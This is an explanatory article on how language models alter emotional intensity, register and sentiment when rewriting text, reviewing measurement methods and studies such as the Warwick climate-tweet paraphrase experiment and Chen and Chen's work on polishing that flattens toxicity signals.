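# How Language Models Change Emotional Intensity and Register When They Paraphrase, Translate or Summarize

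## What intensity and register are, and how a rewrite can change them

A language model is a computer program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue or answer the text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, as do the writing tools in many email programs and phone keyboards. People often use these tools to tidy an email, translate a letter or shorten a long thread. These are all kinds of rewriting, which means turning a text into another text with the same intended content. Polishing is rewriting within one language to make a text read better before its writer sends it. A rewrite can keep everything the writer meant and still change how strongly the writer seems to mean it.

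Suppose a tenant writes to a letting agent:

> This is the third time I'm writing about the heating. My daughter's room is 12 degrees and you lot can't even be bothered to reply. Fix it this week or I'm going to the council.

A softened rewrite might run:

> I am writing for the third time about the heating. My daughter's room is currently at 12 degrees, and I have not yet received a reply. I would be grateful for a repair this week, as I may otherwise need to contact the council.

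A sharpened one:

> This is the THIRD time I've had to write about the heating. My daughter is sleeping at 12 degrees while you sit there and ignore us, which is a disgrace. Fix it this week or I'm reporting you to the council.

And a faithful one:

> This is my third message about the heating. It is 12 degrees in my daughter's room and none of you can be bothered to answer. Fix it this week or I go to the council.

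Intensity is how strongly a text expresses a feeling, judgement or attitude. All four messages are angry, but to different degrees. Researchers usually measure intensity on a numerical scale. *Exploring Fine-Tuned Embeddings that Model Intensifiers for Emotion Analysis* (2019) describes one standard task, in which a program scores how strongly a tweet expresses a given emotion, from 0 to 1. Neighbouring emotions can also mark different levels of intensity. *Emotion and Sentiment Guided Paraphrasing* (Xie and Agrawal, 2023) treats annoyance as a milder neighbour of anger, and in one of its sentence pairs a man who is "angry" to learn something becomes "upset" to learn it.

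Register is the kind of language (formal, casual, vulgar, intimate) that fits a situation and a relationship. "You lot can't even be bothered" is casual and rude, while "I have not yet received a reply" belongs in a business letter. The softened rewrite changed both register and intensity, as rewrites often do, but either can change without the other. "Your continued silence is a disgrace to your profession" is formal and furious, while "Heating's still off btw, no rush" is casual and calm. If a tool removes the anger whenever someone asks for a more professional tone, it changes intensity when the user asked only for a change in register.

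A rewrite can also change a text's sentiment, stance and moral framing. Sentiment is the positive, neutral or negative leaning of a text, usually given as a score. All four messages lean negative, so a sentiment label alone cannot distinguish them. Stance is the position a text expresses on a question, and how firmly. In the softened version, the tenant still wants the repair, but "I may otherwise need to contact" is much less firm than "I'm going". Moral framing is the choice of words that present an event as right or wrong. "Can't even be bothered" is an accusation, whereas "I have not yet received a reply" describes the lack of a reply without blaming anyone.

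### Softening, sharpening, neutralizing and compression

A rewrite softens a message by making it read as less intense, and sharpens it by making it read as more intense. Either change can appear in a single message, but the other two outcomes appear only across several.

Neutralizing moves both positive and negative texts toward neutral. For example, on a sentiment scale from −1 to 1, a furious complaint might go from −0.8 to −0.3 and a delighted thank-you note from 0.8 to 0.3. Both texts lose most of their feeling, but their average score stays at zero. Neutralizing differs from deliberately making a text milder. Xie and Agrawal wanted milder sentences that still expressed the same view, so they removed from their training data every pair in which either sentence was labeled neutral.

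Compression means that the difference between mild and strong texts shrinks, whatever happens to the average. Take five messages whose anger a perfect reader would score as follows, before and after a model rewrites them:

| | A | B | C | D | E | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Rewritten | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.15 |

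The mean anger score drops by only 0.06, but saying that the model softens anger a little would describe the changes to individual messages poorly. Message A became more than three times as angry, E lost almost half its anger, and the writers of D and E, the two angriest, can no longer be told apart. An office that deals first with messages scoring above 0.6 would prioritize two of the originals and none of the rewritten ones.

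Chen and Chen (2026) point out in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals* that the average can rise while the range shrinks. The term "dynamic range compression" comes from sound engineering, where compressors even out loud and quiet passages. The paper also measures retention, which is how well readings of the rewritten texts track the original writers' states, as a percentage of how well readings of the originals do. In the five-message example, a perfect reader still gets the order nearly right, and retention is about 97%. If the reader makes a random error of 0.1 either way, which seems modest for judging anger in a stranger's message, retention falls to roughly half, because the rewritten messages now differ by less than the reader's error.

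A model may also refuse to rewrite a text. A refusal conveys none of the message, so it can't be rated on the scale, and a study that leaves refusals out of its averages can make a tool look more faithful than it is.

### Four ways to measure intensity, and what each misses

The simplest method is to count words from a list. *Measuring Psychological States Through Semantic Projection* (2026) describes VADER, a widely used program that combines a dictionary of positive and negative words with rules for negation, intensifiers, punctuation and capital letters. VADER returns positive, neutral and negative scores and one combined score. The NRC lexicon links words to emotions such as anger, fear and joy. An advantage of word lists is that anyone can check which words produced the result. But counting words treats the sarcastic complaint "Lovely, another night at 12 degrees" as praise, and "He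 called me a filthy liar and I let it go" as abuse, although its writer is calm.

Word lists have even more trouble detecting strong feeling expressed in plain words. *AIPsy-Affect* (2026) tests VADER on short stories that convey an emotion without naming it. VADER distinguished the emotional stories from neutral ones, but it did so through words for events, such as "died" in a story of medical failure and "violations" in one of financial betrayal. None of the 441 strongly charged dictionary words in the stories named an emotion, and VADER's scores for the moderately intense stories did not differ significantly from its scores for neutral text. A rewrite that still mentions a death but no longer conveys grief could therefore get the same score as the original.

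Researchers also lose information when they turn scores into labels. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (2026) uses a common rule that labels a text positive if VADER's combined score is 0.05 or more. Faint approval and rapture then get the same label, so the labels don't show when a rewrite softens one into the other.

Trained classifiers are the second method. Developers train a program on many texts that people have labelled, and it learns to predict the label or score of a new text. Because it learns from whole sentences, it can pick up some irony and some plainly worded feeling if the examples contained them, but quoted insults can still mislead it. It is also limited by its examples. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* finds that such programs miss more of the emotion men express, and a classifier that misses the anger in an original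 cannot detect its removal in a rewrite. A classifier trained on unaided writing may also misjudge polished writing because it is different, so Chen and Chen trained a second set of classifiers on polished text to see how much of the apparent loss was real.

The third method is to have another language model rate the text. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) prints its prompt, which sets a scale from 1 (purely factual) to 7 (overwhelming emotion), with separate marks for the lowest and highest level anywhere in the text. The top of the scale mentions hyperbole, exclamations and capital letters, so a short, cold, furious letter with none of these may well get a middling mark. *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues, 2025) supports the method in general. But *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) notes that several earlier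 studies found model judges' scores bunched toward the middle of the scale. This bunching compresses the originals' scores too, and so understates how much range the rewrite removed.

Human ratings are the usual standard for judging the other three. People generally handle irony and quotation better, but their ratings are slow and expensive to collect, and raters disagree with one another. Raters also have to guess what the writer felt. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 123 social media users uploaded 729 of their own posts and marked which of 27 emotions, if any, each one expressed. Six other people and five language models of the time then labelled every post. Their agreement with the writers ranged from 0 to 0.45 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models did somewhat better than the people, and readers who shared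 the writer's age group, gender and race did better than those who did not.

That experiment measured which emotion a post expressed, not how strongly, and more than half the posts included images, so the numbers do not apply directly here, though the distinction behind them does. A stranger's rating measures how a text reads, which is what matters when judging whether a rewrite has softened or sharpened it. The rating is a weaker guide to what the writer felt, or to what the letting agent would have understood, since the agent may know that this tenant doesn't normally complain.

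Because each method has different weaknesses, some researchers combine several. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), for instance, applies emotion-word counts, comparisons of overall meaning and a model as judge to the same essays.

### Why a check of meaning can pass a rewrite that has lost its anger

Developers of rewriting tools test whether meaning survives. According to *Backtranslation and paraphrasing in the LLM era?* (2025), the most common tests use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that similar content gets similar numbers. Cosine similarity treats two such lists as vectors, A and B, and divides their dot product by the product of their lengths, A·B / (‖A‖‖B‖). It equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. BERTScore, a related score, also uses embeddings.

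Embedding similarity scores have long stayed high even when a change of wording alters a sentence's intensity or reverses its meaning. *Social Emotion Mining Techniques for Facebook Posts Reaction Prediction* (2017) reports a similarity of about 0.93 between "I really love your car" and "I really hate your car". *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), which used a newer embedding model, reports that changing "may" to "may very well" in a long sentence about research grants gave a similarity of 0.96, while a negation gave 0.98. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) gives "The weather is cold today" and "It is freezing today" as a pair that should score high because the meaning survives. That is fair for many purposes, but a high score would hide the difference in intensity between "cold" and "freezing".

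Moghadasi (2026), in *Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind*, tested eleven embedding models from 2021 to 2026. A simple classifier could tell from the embeddings whether a sentence was positive or negative with up to 91.3% accuracy. But the cosine similarity of two sentences barely depended on whether their sentiment matched. Pairs with the same sentiment scored only 0.003 to 0.064 higher, on average, than pairs with opposite sentiment. Moghadasi attributes this to developers training the models to put texts on the same topic close together, and "this film is superb" and "this film is dreadful" differ by only one word. Sentiment accounts for only a few percent of the variation among embeddings, too little to have much effect on a score that sums over all of it.

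The small gap is hard to interpret because the scale of cosine scores varies from model to model, and even topic, which embeddings plainly capture, produced gaps of only 0.02 to 0.08. A ranking test is better evidence. When Moghadasi ranked sentences by similarity to a given one, the model whose embeddings made sentiment easiest to read scored 64.3 out of 100 for putting same-sentiment sentences first, where a random order would score about 50. Praise and blame are also easier to tell apart by cosine score than the tenant's message and its softened version, which are both negative.

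People can also accept a rewrite that changes intensity or register if they are judging the information it conveys. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), four of the researchers compared 20 Reddit posts with a language model's rewrites and rated their similarity 2.97 out of 3 on average, using a rubric about the information in each text.

Factual consistency checks, which test whether every claim in the new text follows from the old one, are biased toward softened rewrites. A weaker claim follows from a stronger one, but not the other way round. If it is freezing, it must be cold, but it can be cold without freezing. Such a check may therefore flag a sharpened rewrite that adds "you sit there and ignore us" but pass the softened one, which correctly reports the third message, the 12 degrees, the missing reply and the council.

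*Mind the Style Gap* (2025) argues that a measure of content has to allow for changes in style, and its own measure gives a high score to any text that is a likely restyling, paraphrase or repetition of its source. This suits a user who asked for a different tone, but if the user didn't ask for one, intensity needs to be measured separately.

### How much everyday text passes through a model

The best evidence on ordinary correspondence runs only to September 2024. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that models helped write about 18% of the text in complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, up to 24% in corporate press releases, nearly 14% in United Nations press releases and just under 10% in small firms' job advertisements. The same method flagged about 1.5% of complaint text from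 before ChatGPT, which roughly indicates its false-positive rate. The complaints matter most here because a complaint's force may affect its outcome. The share of model-assisted text was slightly higher in areas with fewer graduates (19.9%) than in areas with more (17.4%).

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, found signs of substantial AI writing or editing on 10% of English-language web pages in July 2026, and on over a third of those published since ChatGPT's release. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) put the share at about 24% of pages in all languages in August. Pew counted the pages that one detector flagged, while Visokay and colleagues combined two detectors, corrected for missed cases and false alarms, and left out very short pages, which probably explains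 much of the difference. They also found that growth had sped up since January 2025, from 4.6 to 8.1 percentage points a year, with about four-fifths of the increase on poorly connected sites such as those of small businesses and private individuals.

The share of social media posts flagged as AI-written varies widely by platform. According to *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), a detector flagged about 2.5% of Reddit posts from January 2022 to July 2024 and about 40% of articles on Medium and Quora. The Reddit figure is weak evidence of any AI use, since *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024) gives a false-alarm rate of 1.70% for its detector on that site. In *Scrolling through ghosts*, Cui (2026) reported that 18% of posts scanned between July and October 2026 were flagged as AI-written: 42% on LinkedIn, 25% on Facebook, 13% on X and about 5% on Reddit. The LinkedIn share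 had been about 30% in March, according to Bloomberg's *AI Writes Almost Half of LinkedIn Posts Despite Slop Crackdown* (2026). The data come from GPTZero, a company that sells AI detection, and cover only posts that users of its browser extension scrolled past, so they are not a random sample.

None of these estimates separates text that a person wrote and a model rewrote from text that a model wrote from scratch, which had no original intensity to lose. Usage records suggest that much of this text is rewritten. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) finds that editing text accounts for almost a quarter of all use of Microsoft's workplace chatbot, and a Harvard summary of research on ChatGPT reports that about two-thirds of work-related writing requests ask it to modify existing text. The web and social media counts also miss summaries that people read on their own screens, which never reach the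 public web.

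## Climate tweets rephrased by a chatbot

In 2023, Yifei Wang, Ashkan Eshghi, Yi Ding and Ram Gopal of Warwick Business School had ChatGPT rephrase 50,000 tweets about climate change and checked whether the sentiment changed. A first version of the study came out that October, according to IT Brief UK's *Warwick study reveals sentiment shifts in text rewritten by AI* (2023), and the finished article, *Echoes of authenticity*, appeared in PNAS Nexus in February 2025. The researchers were mainly concerned about sentiment analysis, which companies, pollsters and social scientists use to gauge public feeling from large numbers of posts. If a chatbot has reworded many of those posts, the sentiment scores partly reflect its changes.

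The tweets date from 2019 to 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so people almost certainly wrote them unaided. The model had to paraphrase each tweet within Twitter's character limit, according to *When AI Polishes Our Words, Does It Polish Away Our Feelings?* (Maddox, 2026), a popular account of the study. The researchers then compared the sentiment of each tweet with that of its paraphrase. This holds the writer, topic and date constant, which rules out most other explanations for a difference in score.

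Warwick Business School's *How generative AI distorts human sentiment* describes the first version, in which GPT-4 rephrased the tweets and VADER, the word-list program, scored their sentiment. VADER gives each listed word a value between −4 and 4, such as 1.9 for "good", 3.1 for "great" and −2.5 for "horrible". It adds up the values, adjusts the sum for things like capital letters and exclamation marks, and converts the result, x, to a score between −1 and 1 with the formula x/√(x² + 15). For example, "This heatwave is HORRIBLE!!!" scores −0.73, while "This heatwave is horrible." scores −0.54. A paraphrase with no listed words scores 0, however gloomy it is.

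### Which way the tweets moved

The chatbot moved both strongly positive and strongly negative tweets closer to neutral, and Warwick Business School reports that the scores varied less after rephrasing. Negative tweets moved further than positive ones, which raised the average slightly. The school calls this an "overall shift towards positivity", but it can happen even when positive tweets become less positive. For example, if a tweet at −0.6 goes to −0.3 and one at 0.6 goes to 0.4, their average rises from 0 to 0.05, although the positive tweet's score has fallen by a third.

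The size of the shift is less clear. Maddox calls the change in the average small and the gap between negative and positive tweets moderate, and neither Warwick Business School nor ScienceBlog's *AI Writing Tools Quietly Neutralize Human Emotions* gives a figure for either. ScienceBlog reports that the changes were not random fluctuations, but with 50,000 pairs even a tiny average change would be distinguishable from chance.

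Some of this movement would also be expected from any rewording, by a person or a machine, because of regression to the mean. Some tweets get extreme scores partly because of the particular words the writer happened to choose. Rewording removes that element of chance, so on average their scores move closer to the middle. But this effect alone would leave the overall spread unchanged, because about as many moderate tweets would move outward as extreme ones moved inward. The spread shrank, so the model had an additional effect. A set of human paraphrases would show how large it was.

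One explanation for the greater change in negative tweets is positivity bias. *CLEAR* (2025), a study of how models rewrite arguments, describes this as a tendency for model-written text to sound more positive than human text. If a model makes every tweet more neutral and also slightly more positive, the two effects add up on an angry tweet and partly cancel on a happy one. That would produce the pattern the Warwick team found, though their experiment can't separate the two effects.

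Studies of text that models write from scratch support the shift toward neutral sentiment better than the shift toward positive sentiment. *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (2025), a survey, finds that studies consistently report more neutral sentiment in generated text than in human text but disagree about whether it contains more positive or more negative sentiment. One study in the survey found less fear and anger in generated news articles, while another found generated hotel reviews more emotional than human ones. Models have also made some news articles more emotional when rewriting them.

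### Other instructions, a stronger model and product reviews

Wang and colleagues instructed the model to preserve the tweet's sentiment, but the rephrased tweets still moved toward neutral. The instruction may have reduced the shift, since Maddox writes only that it did not eliminate the tendency.

The instruction may also have been the wrong one. A model that changes "I'm furious about this" to "I'm concerned about this" has arguably complied, because the sentiment is still negative, but it has reduced the intensity. An instruction to "keep it exactly as angry as it is" might work better.

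Asking the model to focus on correcting grammar did not remove the shift either. This may be partly due to how the shift was measured. A copy editor who changed "HORRIBLE!!!" to "horrible." would take a quarter off the VADER score in the heatwave example without changing a word. Chen and Chen, who measured retention with trained classifiers, found that grammar-only requests kept nearly everything. The two results conflict less than they seem to if much of what a grammar check removes from a tweet is capitals and exclamation marks, although it is debatable whether those are errors or part of the writer's tone.

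A more advanced model produced the same broad pattern. So did a test on thousands of Amazon product reviews, in which rephrasing reduced both positive and negative sentiment. The review results make it less likely that the effect depends on something peculiar to climate tweets, such as their politics or length. The loss of sentiment also matters less for reviews in practice. Unlike tweets, they usually come with a star rating that the customer picks separately, so a company can still see that a lukewarm paragraph came with a one-star rating.

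### Rerunning an earlier study on the rephrased tweets

Wang and colleagues also tested how the shift affects research results. They took an earlier study of how the COVID-19 pandemic affected sentiment in tweets about climate change, ran its analysis on both the original tweets and the rephrased versions, and compared the estimates. Nothing else differed between the runs, so any disagreement had to come from the rephrasing.

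According to Maddox, several relationships kept their direction, some effects became weaker, and the statistical importance of certain factors changed. These are two separate kinds of damage, and a little algebra shows why. Suppose that rephrasing turns an original score y into

a + b·y + e

where a is a constant shift, b is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much of the original differences remains, and e is random variation from the model's choice of words. An effect of size β in the original data then shows up as roughly b·β. If b is 0.7, every effect looks 30% smaller.

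Uniform shrinkage can't change which effects are statistically significant, but random variation added by the model can. Significance depends on the ratio of an estimate to its standard error (the estimate's typical margin of error), and if the model adds no random variation, both shrink by the same factor. For example, an effect of 0.023 with a standard error of 0.010 has a ratio of 2.3, which passes the usual threshold of about 1.96. If the unexplained variation among the original tweets has a standard deviation of 0.4, and the model adds random variation with a standard deviation of 0.2, the effect falls to 0.016 but the standard error falls only to 0.0086. The ratio drops to about 1.9, so a real effect is no longer significant.

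The change in significance in the rerun suggests that the model added noise, weakened the emotion in some tweets more than others, or both, rather than just weakening it evenly. The Warwick team's main result already shows that negative tweets shifted more. An event that made people angrier would therefore look weaker in rephrased data than an equally strong event that made them happier.

The rerun replaced every tweet, which is an extreme case. A real collection mixes rephrased and untouched posts, so the average distortion is smaller, but it changes over time with the share of rephrased posts. Suppose that the average angry tweet scores −0.40 every year before rephrasing, that rephrasing weakens its score by 30%, and that the rephrased share rises from zero to 13%, a rough estimate based on Cui's figure for flagged posts on X. The average would move to about −0.38. With 50,000 angry tweets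 from each period, the difference would be around six standard errors, and a researcher could easily report that the public had calmed down even though nobody's feelings had changed.

Researchers can also change a text's register deliberately. *Identifying Public Response Topics to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's COVID-19 Communications on Social Media* (2026) used language models to rephrase the public's replies to the agency's tweets in a style closer to the agency's own before sorting them by topic. This is reasonable for finding topics, since a reply about masks is still about masks after rephrasing. But the rephrased replies would be a poor measure of how angry people were, because the models had moved their style toward the agency's.

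### Estimating the original score, or training the model

Wang and colleagues propose two remedies. One corrects the sentiment measurement without changing the rephrased text. The researchers train a statistical model on pairs of original and rephrased tweets to predict the original's sentiment from the rephrased version's. According to ScienceBlog, these predictions recovered the original tone.

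The correction requires information that was available in the experiment but isn't available outside it. An analyst has to know which posts a chatbot rephrased, since correcting an untouched post would make it look more extreme than it was. This is hard to determine for short posts, because AI detectors have little text to work with. The analyst also needs pairs of original and rephrased posts that resemble what users really did. Rephrasing old tweets with one model and one prompt is an easy way to produce pairs, but people use many models, ask for different things and edit the results by hand.

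If a furious tweet and a mildly annoyed one get the same score after the model rephrases them, a predictor that uses only the score must give both the same estimate, somewhere in between, even with perfect pairs. These estimates are good enough for an average over thousands of posts, where the errors cancel, but much less useful to an office trying to find the angriest complaint.

The alternative is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on selected examples, in this case so that its rewrites keep more of the original feeling. ScienceBlog reports that the fine-tuned model produced text whose sentiment patterns better matched human writing. If the rewriting tool is faithful, nobody has to detect who used it. But this approach requires suitable training examples, the ability to fine-tune the model, and a company willing to put the result into the product people use. It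 also can't correct posts that other tools have already rewritten. Matching overall sentiment patterns doesn't guarantee that each message keeps its original feeling. A model could reproduce the right proportions of angry and happy tweets while making some angry tweets milder and some mild ones angry, which would satisfy a pollster but misrepresent individual writers.

### How much rests on the word list and on older models

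VADER, which scores sentiment using a list of words, is a crude tool for tweets about contested subjects. *Use of large language models as a scalable approach to understanding public health discourse* (2024) applied it to tweets about vaccines. The most common result was neutral, and the median score was 0. The paper also compared VADER's labels with experts' judgements of each tweet's stance on vaccines, and VADER did worse than a rule that gave every tweet the most common label. The comparison is a little unfair because sentiment and stance are different, but it shows that tweets making a definite point often contain few words on VADER's list.

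VADER's reliance on a word list could exaggerate the Warwick result. When a model replaces "sucks", which is on the list, with an unlisted phrase of equal force, the score goes to zero even though readers notice no difference. This seems unlikely to explain the whole shift, since exclamation marks and swear words do carry feeling, but human ratings of the same pairs would better measure how much feeling is lost on readers.

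Another study points in a similar direction, though it used a different instrument and concerns a different task. In *Consistency of Responses and Continuations Generated by Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12,200 tweets and 10,900 Reddit posts and comments about climate change to four models: Gemma 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one condition, each model replied to the post. In the other, it was told to assume the role of the post's author and expand the passage. A trained classifier then sorted the originals and the output into six emotions and neutral. All four models wrote with less emotional intensity than the people had, in both conditions, and often replaced negative emotions with neutral or positive ones.

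When Gemma replied to posts, more than half of its replies in every emotional category were neutral. When it continued posts as their author, the continuation kept the original label for 38% of fearful posts, 34% of angry ones, 13% of sad ones and only 1% of surprised ones. Many of the other continuations were neutral, but a substantial number were angry. Only 40% of the neutral posts got a neutral continuation. A model whose replies are mostly neutral can therefore still produce angry text when it writes as someone else, at least on a subject where many of the human authors are angry too.

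Replying to a tweet and continuing it both differ from rephrasing it, and replying differs more. A reply has a different speaker, so it isn't supposed to carry the same feeling. If someone posts that the planet is dying and nobody cares, a calm answer doesn't soften the post, and a friend might well answer calmly too. The same caution applies to *EmoXpt* (Pyreddy and Zaman, 2025), which found ChatGPT's replies to tweets about AI consistently more positive than human ones. A continuation is closer to rephrasing because the model takes on the writer's voice, but it adds new sentences instead of replacing the old ones, and a writer who opens in anger may reasonably go on to an argument. These studies do show the style models default to when nobody specifies one. That default is a plausible source of the shift in rephrased tweets, but the studies don't measure how large the shift is.

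All the models in the climate studies are now well behind the best available, and nobody appears to have repeated the Warwick experiment on models released in 2026. The nearest substitute is *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), which tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, on drafting and improving social media posts. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's summary, models changed the direction of users' messages on contested topics even when told to preserve the meaning. Although this finding concerns opinion rather than strength of feeling, it gives little reason to assume that newer models follow such instructions faithfully. Repeating the Warwick test would be cheap, since 50,000 tweets come to two or three million words at most.

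## Polished messages and the hostile sender

A moderator deciding whether to remove a comment, or a clerk deciding which complaint to open first, has to guess from a single text how hostile, rude or distressed its writer is. Chen and Chen tested how accurate such guesses remain after a language model has polished the text. One small model removed most of the difference between hostile and mild comments, while another preserved nearly all of it.

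### A sender, a polisher and a reader

The study models how polishing affects communication between a sender and a reader. The sender writes a message that shows their state, such as how hostile they are. A polisher rewrites the message, and the reader, who never sees the original, estimates the sender's state from the polished version. If polishing is harmless, these estimates should track the senders' states about as well as estimates from the originals would.

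Chen and Chen took 33,841 messages from seven existing collections in which people had rated or labelled each text. The messages cover six social signals (toxicity, politeness, emotion intensity, distress, empathy and irony) and two controls, sentiment and topic, which any competent rewrite should preserve. The toxicity messages are online comments, the politeness messages are requests between users of Wikipedia and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, and most of the rest are tweets.

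The four polishers were Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. All four are small by current standards, with about 7 to 14 billion parameters, and anyone can download and run them to reproduce the rewrites. The main request was one that a user might well type: "Please polish this message before I send it. Keep its meaning." As a control, Chen and Chen also used ordinary translation programs to translate every message into German and back. This rewords a text without trying to improve it, so it shows how much of any loss comes from rewording alone.

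Chen and Chen also used programs as the readers. They trained one for each signal, starting from RoBERTa-large, an older language model, and using up to 4,000 original messages. Another reader, Qwen3-14B, rated each message from 0 to 100 without this training.

Retention compares how well a reader does on the two versions:

retention = corr(readings of the polished messages, states) / corr(readings of the originals, states)

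The correlation is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the reader puts the messages in exactly the right order and 0 if its order is unrelated to the right one. For toxicity, the trained reader scored 0.830 on the originals and 0.345 on Llama's polished versions, a retention of 42% (0.345 / 0.830). Irony, sentiment and topic are categories, so measures of classification accuracy replace the correlation.

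The "state" in this formula is other people's judgement of the original message. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) defines toxicity as anything rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that would make someone want to leave a conversation. According to *civil comments*, the Hugging Face page that hosts the data, a comment's score is the fraction of raters who called it toxic. A score of 0.89 means that almost nine in ten raters called the comment toxic. It doesn't measure how strongly they objected, so a crude insult and a threat of violence could both score close to 1.

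The politeness scores are less reliable. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues (2013), in *A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors*, had five people rate each request on a slider, as if a co-worker had emailed it. Among Wikipedia requests, all five agreed on whether the request was polite or impolite for 62% of the rudest quarter, but for only 3% to 8% of the two middle quarters. That disagreement is probably one reason the trained reader reached a correlation of only 0.575 with the politeness scores even before any polishing.

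### Which signals survived

The table gives retention under the main request, in percent, with the average share of the original text that each polisher changed.

| | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text changed | 10 | 13 | 25 | 36 | 21 |
| Toxicity | 94 | 90 | 76 | 42 | 92 |
| Politeness | 97 | 95 | 90 | 67 | 89 |
| Distress | 101 | 98 | 98 | 86 | 98 |
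| Emotion intensity | 98 | 99 | 95 | 93 | 93 |
| Empathy | 105 | 107 | 108 | 95 | 100 |
| Irony | 101 | 101 | 100 | 101 | 97 |
| Sentiment | 100 | 99 | 99 | 100 | 99 |
| Topic | 99 | 99 | 99 | 98 | 98 |

Values above 100 mean that the reader did slightly better on the polished text. Those for empathy may well be due to chance, since that test set has only 372 essays.

After Llama rewrote a comment, a reader could still easily recognize its topic and whether it leaned positive or negative, but could no longer judge well how offensive the original had been. The sentiment result is compatible with the climate tweets' shift toward neutral, because this control tests only whether a reader can still sort messages into positive, neutral and negative.

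Polishing also preserved emotion intensity far better than toxicity. The two signals come from different collections, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that polishing can remove a writer's insults while leaving their anger recognizable. For example, the letting agent who gets the tenant's softened message can still tell that the tenant is annoyed when asking for heating a third time, but no longer reads "you lot can't even be bothered".

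Chen and Chen also compared retention with the amount of editing across fourteen conditions: the four polishers under the main request, three of them under each of three other requests, and back-translation. For every ten percent of the text that changed, toxicity retention fell by 9.7 percentage points and politeness retention by 7.8. Retention fell by 2.5 points for emotion intensity, 2.1 for distress and less than one for each of the other signals.

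These rates are a fair rule of thumb, but the kind of change matters as well as the amount. Back-translation changed nearly as much text as Qwen2.5-7B did, but it kept 92% of the toxicity signal, while Qwen2.5-7B kept 76%. Trying to improve a text seems to remove more hostility than rewording it to a similar extent.

### Flat at the hostile end

One pair of comments shows how bad the loss can get. Raters had scored their toxicity at 0.17 and 0.89, and the trained reader scored the originals at 0.33 and 0.93. After Llama polished them, the reader scored them at 0.04 and 0.01, so both now look harmless. The more hostile comment has the lower score, but the difference of 0.03 is well within the reader's error. In one of the comments, Llama changed "some drunk moron will start another one soon" to "it's only a matter of time before another incident occurs", which doesn't blame or even mention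 a person.

To find out where on the scale the loss happens, Chen and Chen plotted the average reading of the polished messages, h, against the average reading of the originals, g, and fitted two straight lines that meet at a point τ. For toxicity under Llama the result was

h ≈ a + 0.59 · min(g − τ, 0) + 0.06 · max(g − τ, 0)

where a is the polished reading at the meeting point. Below τ, two groups of comments whose original readings differ by one unit still differ by 0.59 after polishing. Above it they differ by 0.06, so the line is almost flat. A sound engineer would describe that as a compression ratio of about 17 to 1, which is closer to a limiter, a device that stops a signal from getting any louder than a set level. The most toxic fifth of comments read 1.88 standard deviations lower after polishing, and the least toxic fifth only 0.16 lower.

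Politeness follows this pattern less strongly. Llama made the rudest fifth of requests read 0.70 standard deviations more polite and the politest fifth 0.22 more polite. But polished messages read as more distressed at every level, by 0.61 standard deviations among the calmest writers and 0.27 among the most distressed, which narrowed the difference between calm and distressed writers. Someone looking for people in trouble would find more apparent distress in the polished messages and have a harder time telling whose was serious. Qwen3-14B moved none of these curves by more than 0.19 standard deviations.

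Llama shrank the range of toxicity readings by 39%, but that figure understates the effect. Chen and Chen split the variation in the readings into a part that followed the raters' scores and a part that didn't. Llama removed 95% of the first part and 11% of the second. The polished comments still differed in their toxicity readings, but those differences had little to do with how hostile the originals were.

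### Whether a reader could learn to compensate

Some of the loss might disappear once readers get used to polished text. If a polisher always turns "idiot" into "unhelpful person", a reader who knows this can translate back. But if other writers wrote "unhelpful person" themselves, two different attitudes have produced the same text, and practice won't help the reader tell them apart. Chen and Chen call the recoverable loss a shift and the unrecoverable loss a collapse.

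Earlier work could not tell the two apart. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, classifiers that predicted writers' personal traits did about 6 points worse on rewritten text, but those classifiers had learned only from original text. Chen and Chen therefore trained a second reader on polished messages and tested it on other polished messages. For toxicity under Llama, its correlation with the raters' scores was 0.533. The first reader had scored 0.345 on the same messages and 0.830 on the originals, so retraining recovered

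(0.533 − 0.345) / (0.830 − 0.345) = 39%

of the gap. For politeness it recovered 54%. The rest is lasting loss, at least for a reader of this kind.

The retrained reader doesn't set an upper limit on what can be recovered. On back-translated tweets, retraining made the reader worse at judging emotion intensity (0.680 instead of 0.717), although the information that the first reader had used was still in the text. So a single training run can fall short by a few hundredths, and Chen and Chen trained each reader only once. A shortfall of that size can't explain the remaining gap of 0.30 for toxicity. Still, a stronger reader trained on more than 4,000 examples might recover more than 39%, and so might a person who knows the sender.

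When Chen and Chen told Qwen3-14B that an AI assistant had polished each message and asked it to judge what the original writer felt, its judgments improved very little. The correlation between those judgments and the toxicity scores rose from 0.19 to 0.21, which closed about 6% of the gap to the 0.52 measured on the original messages.

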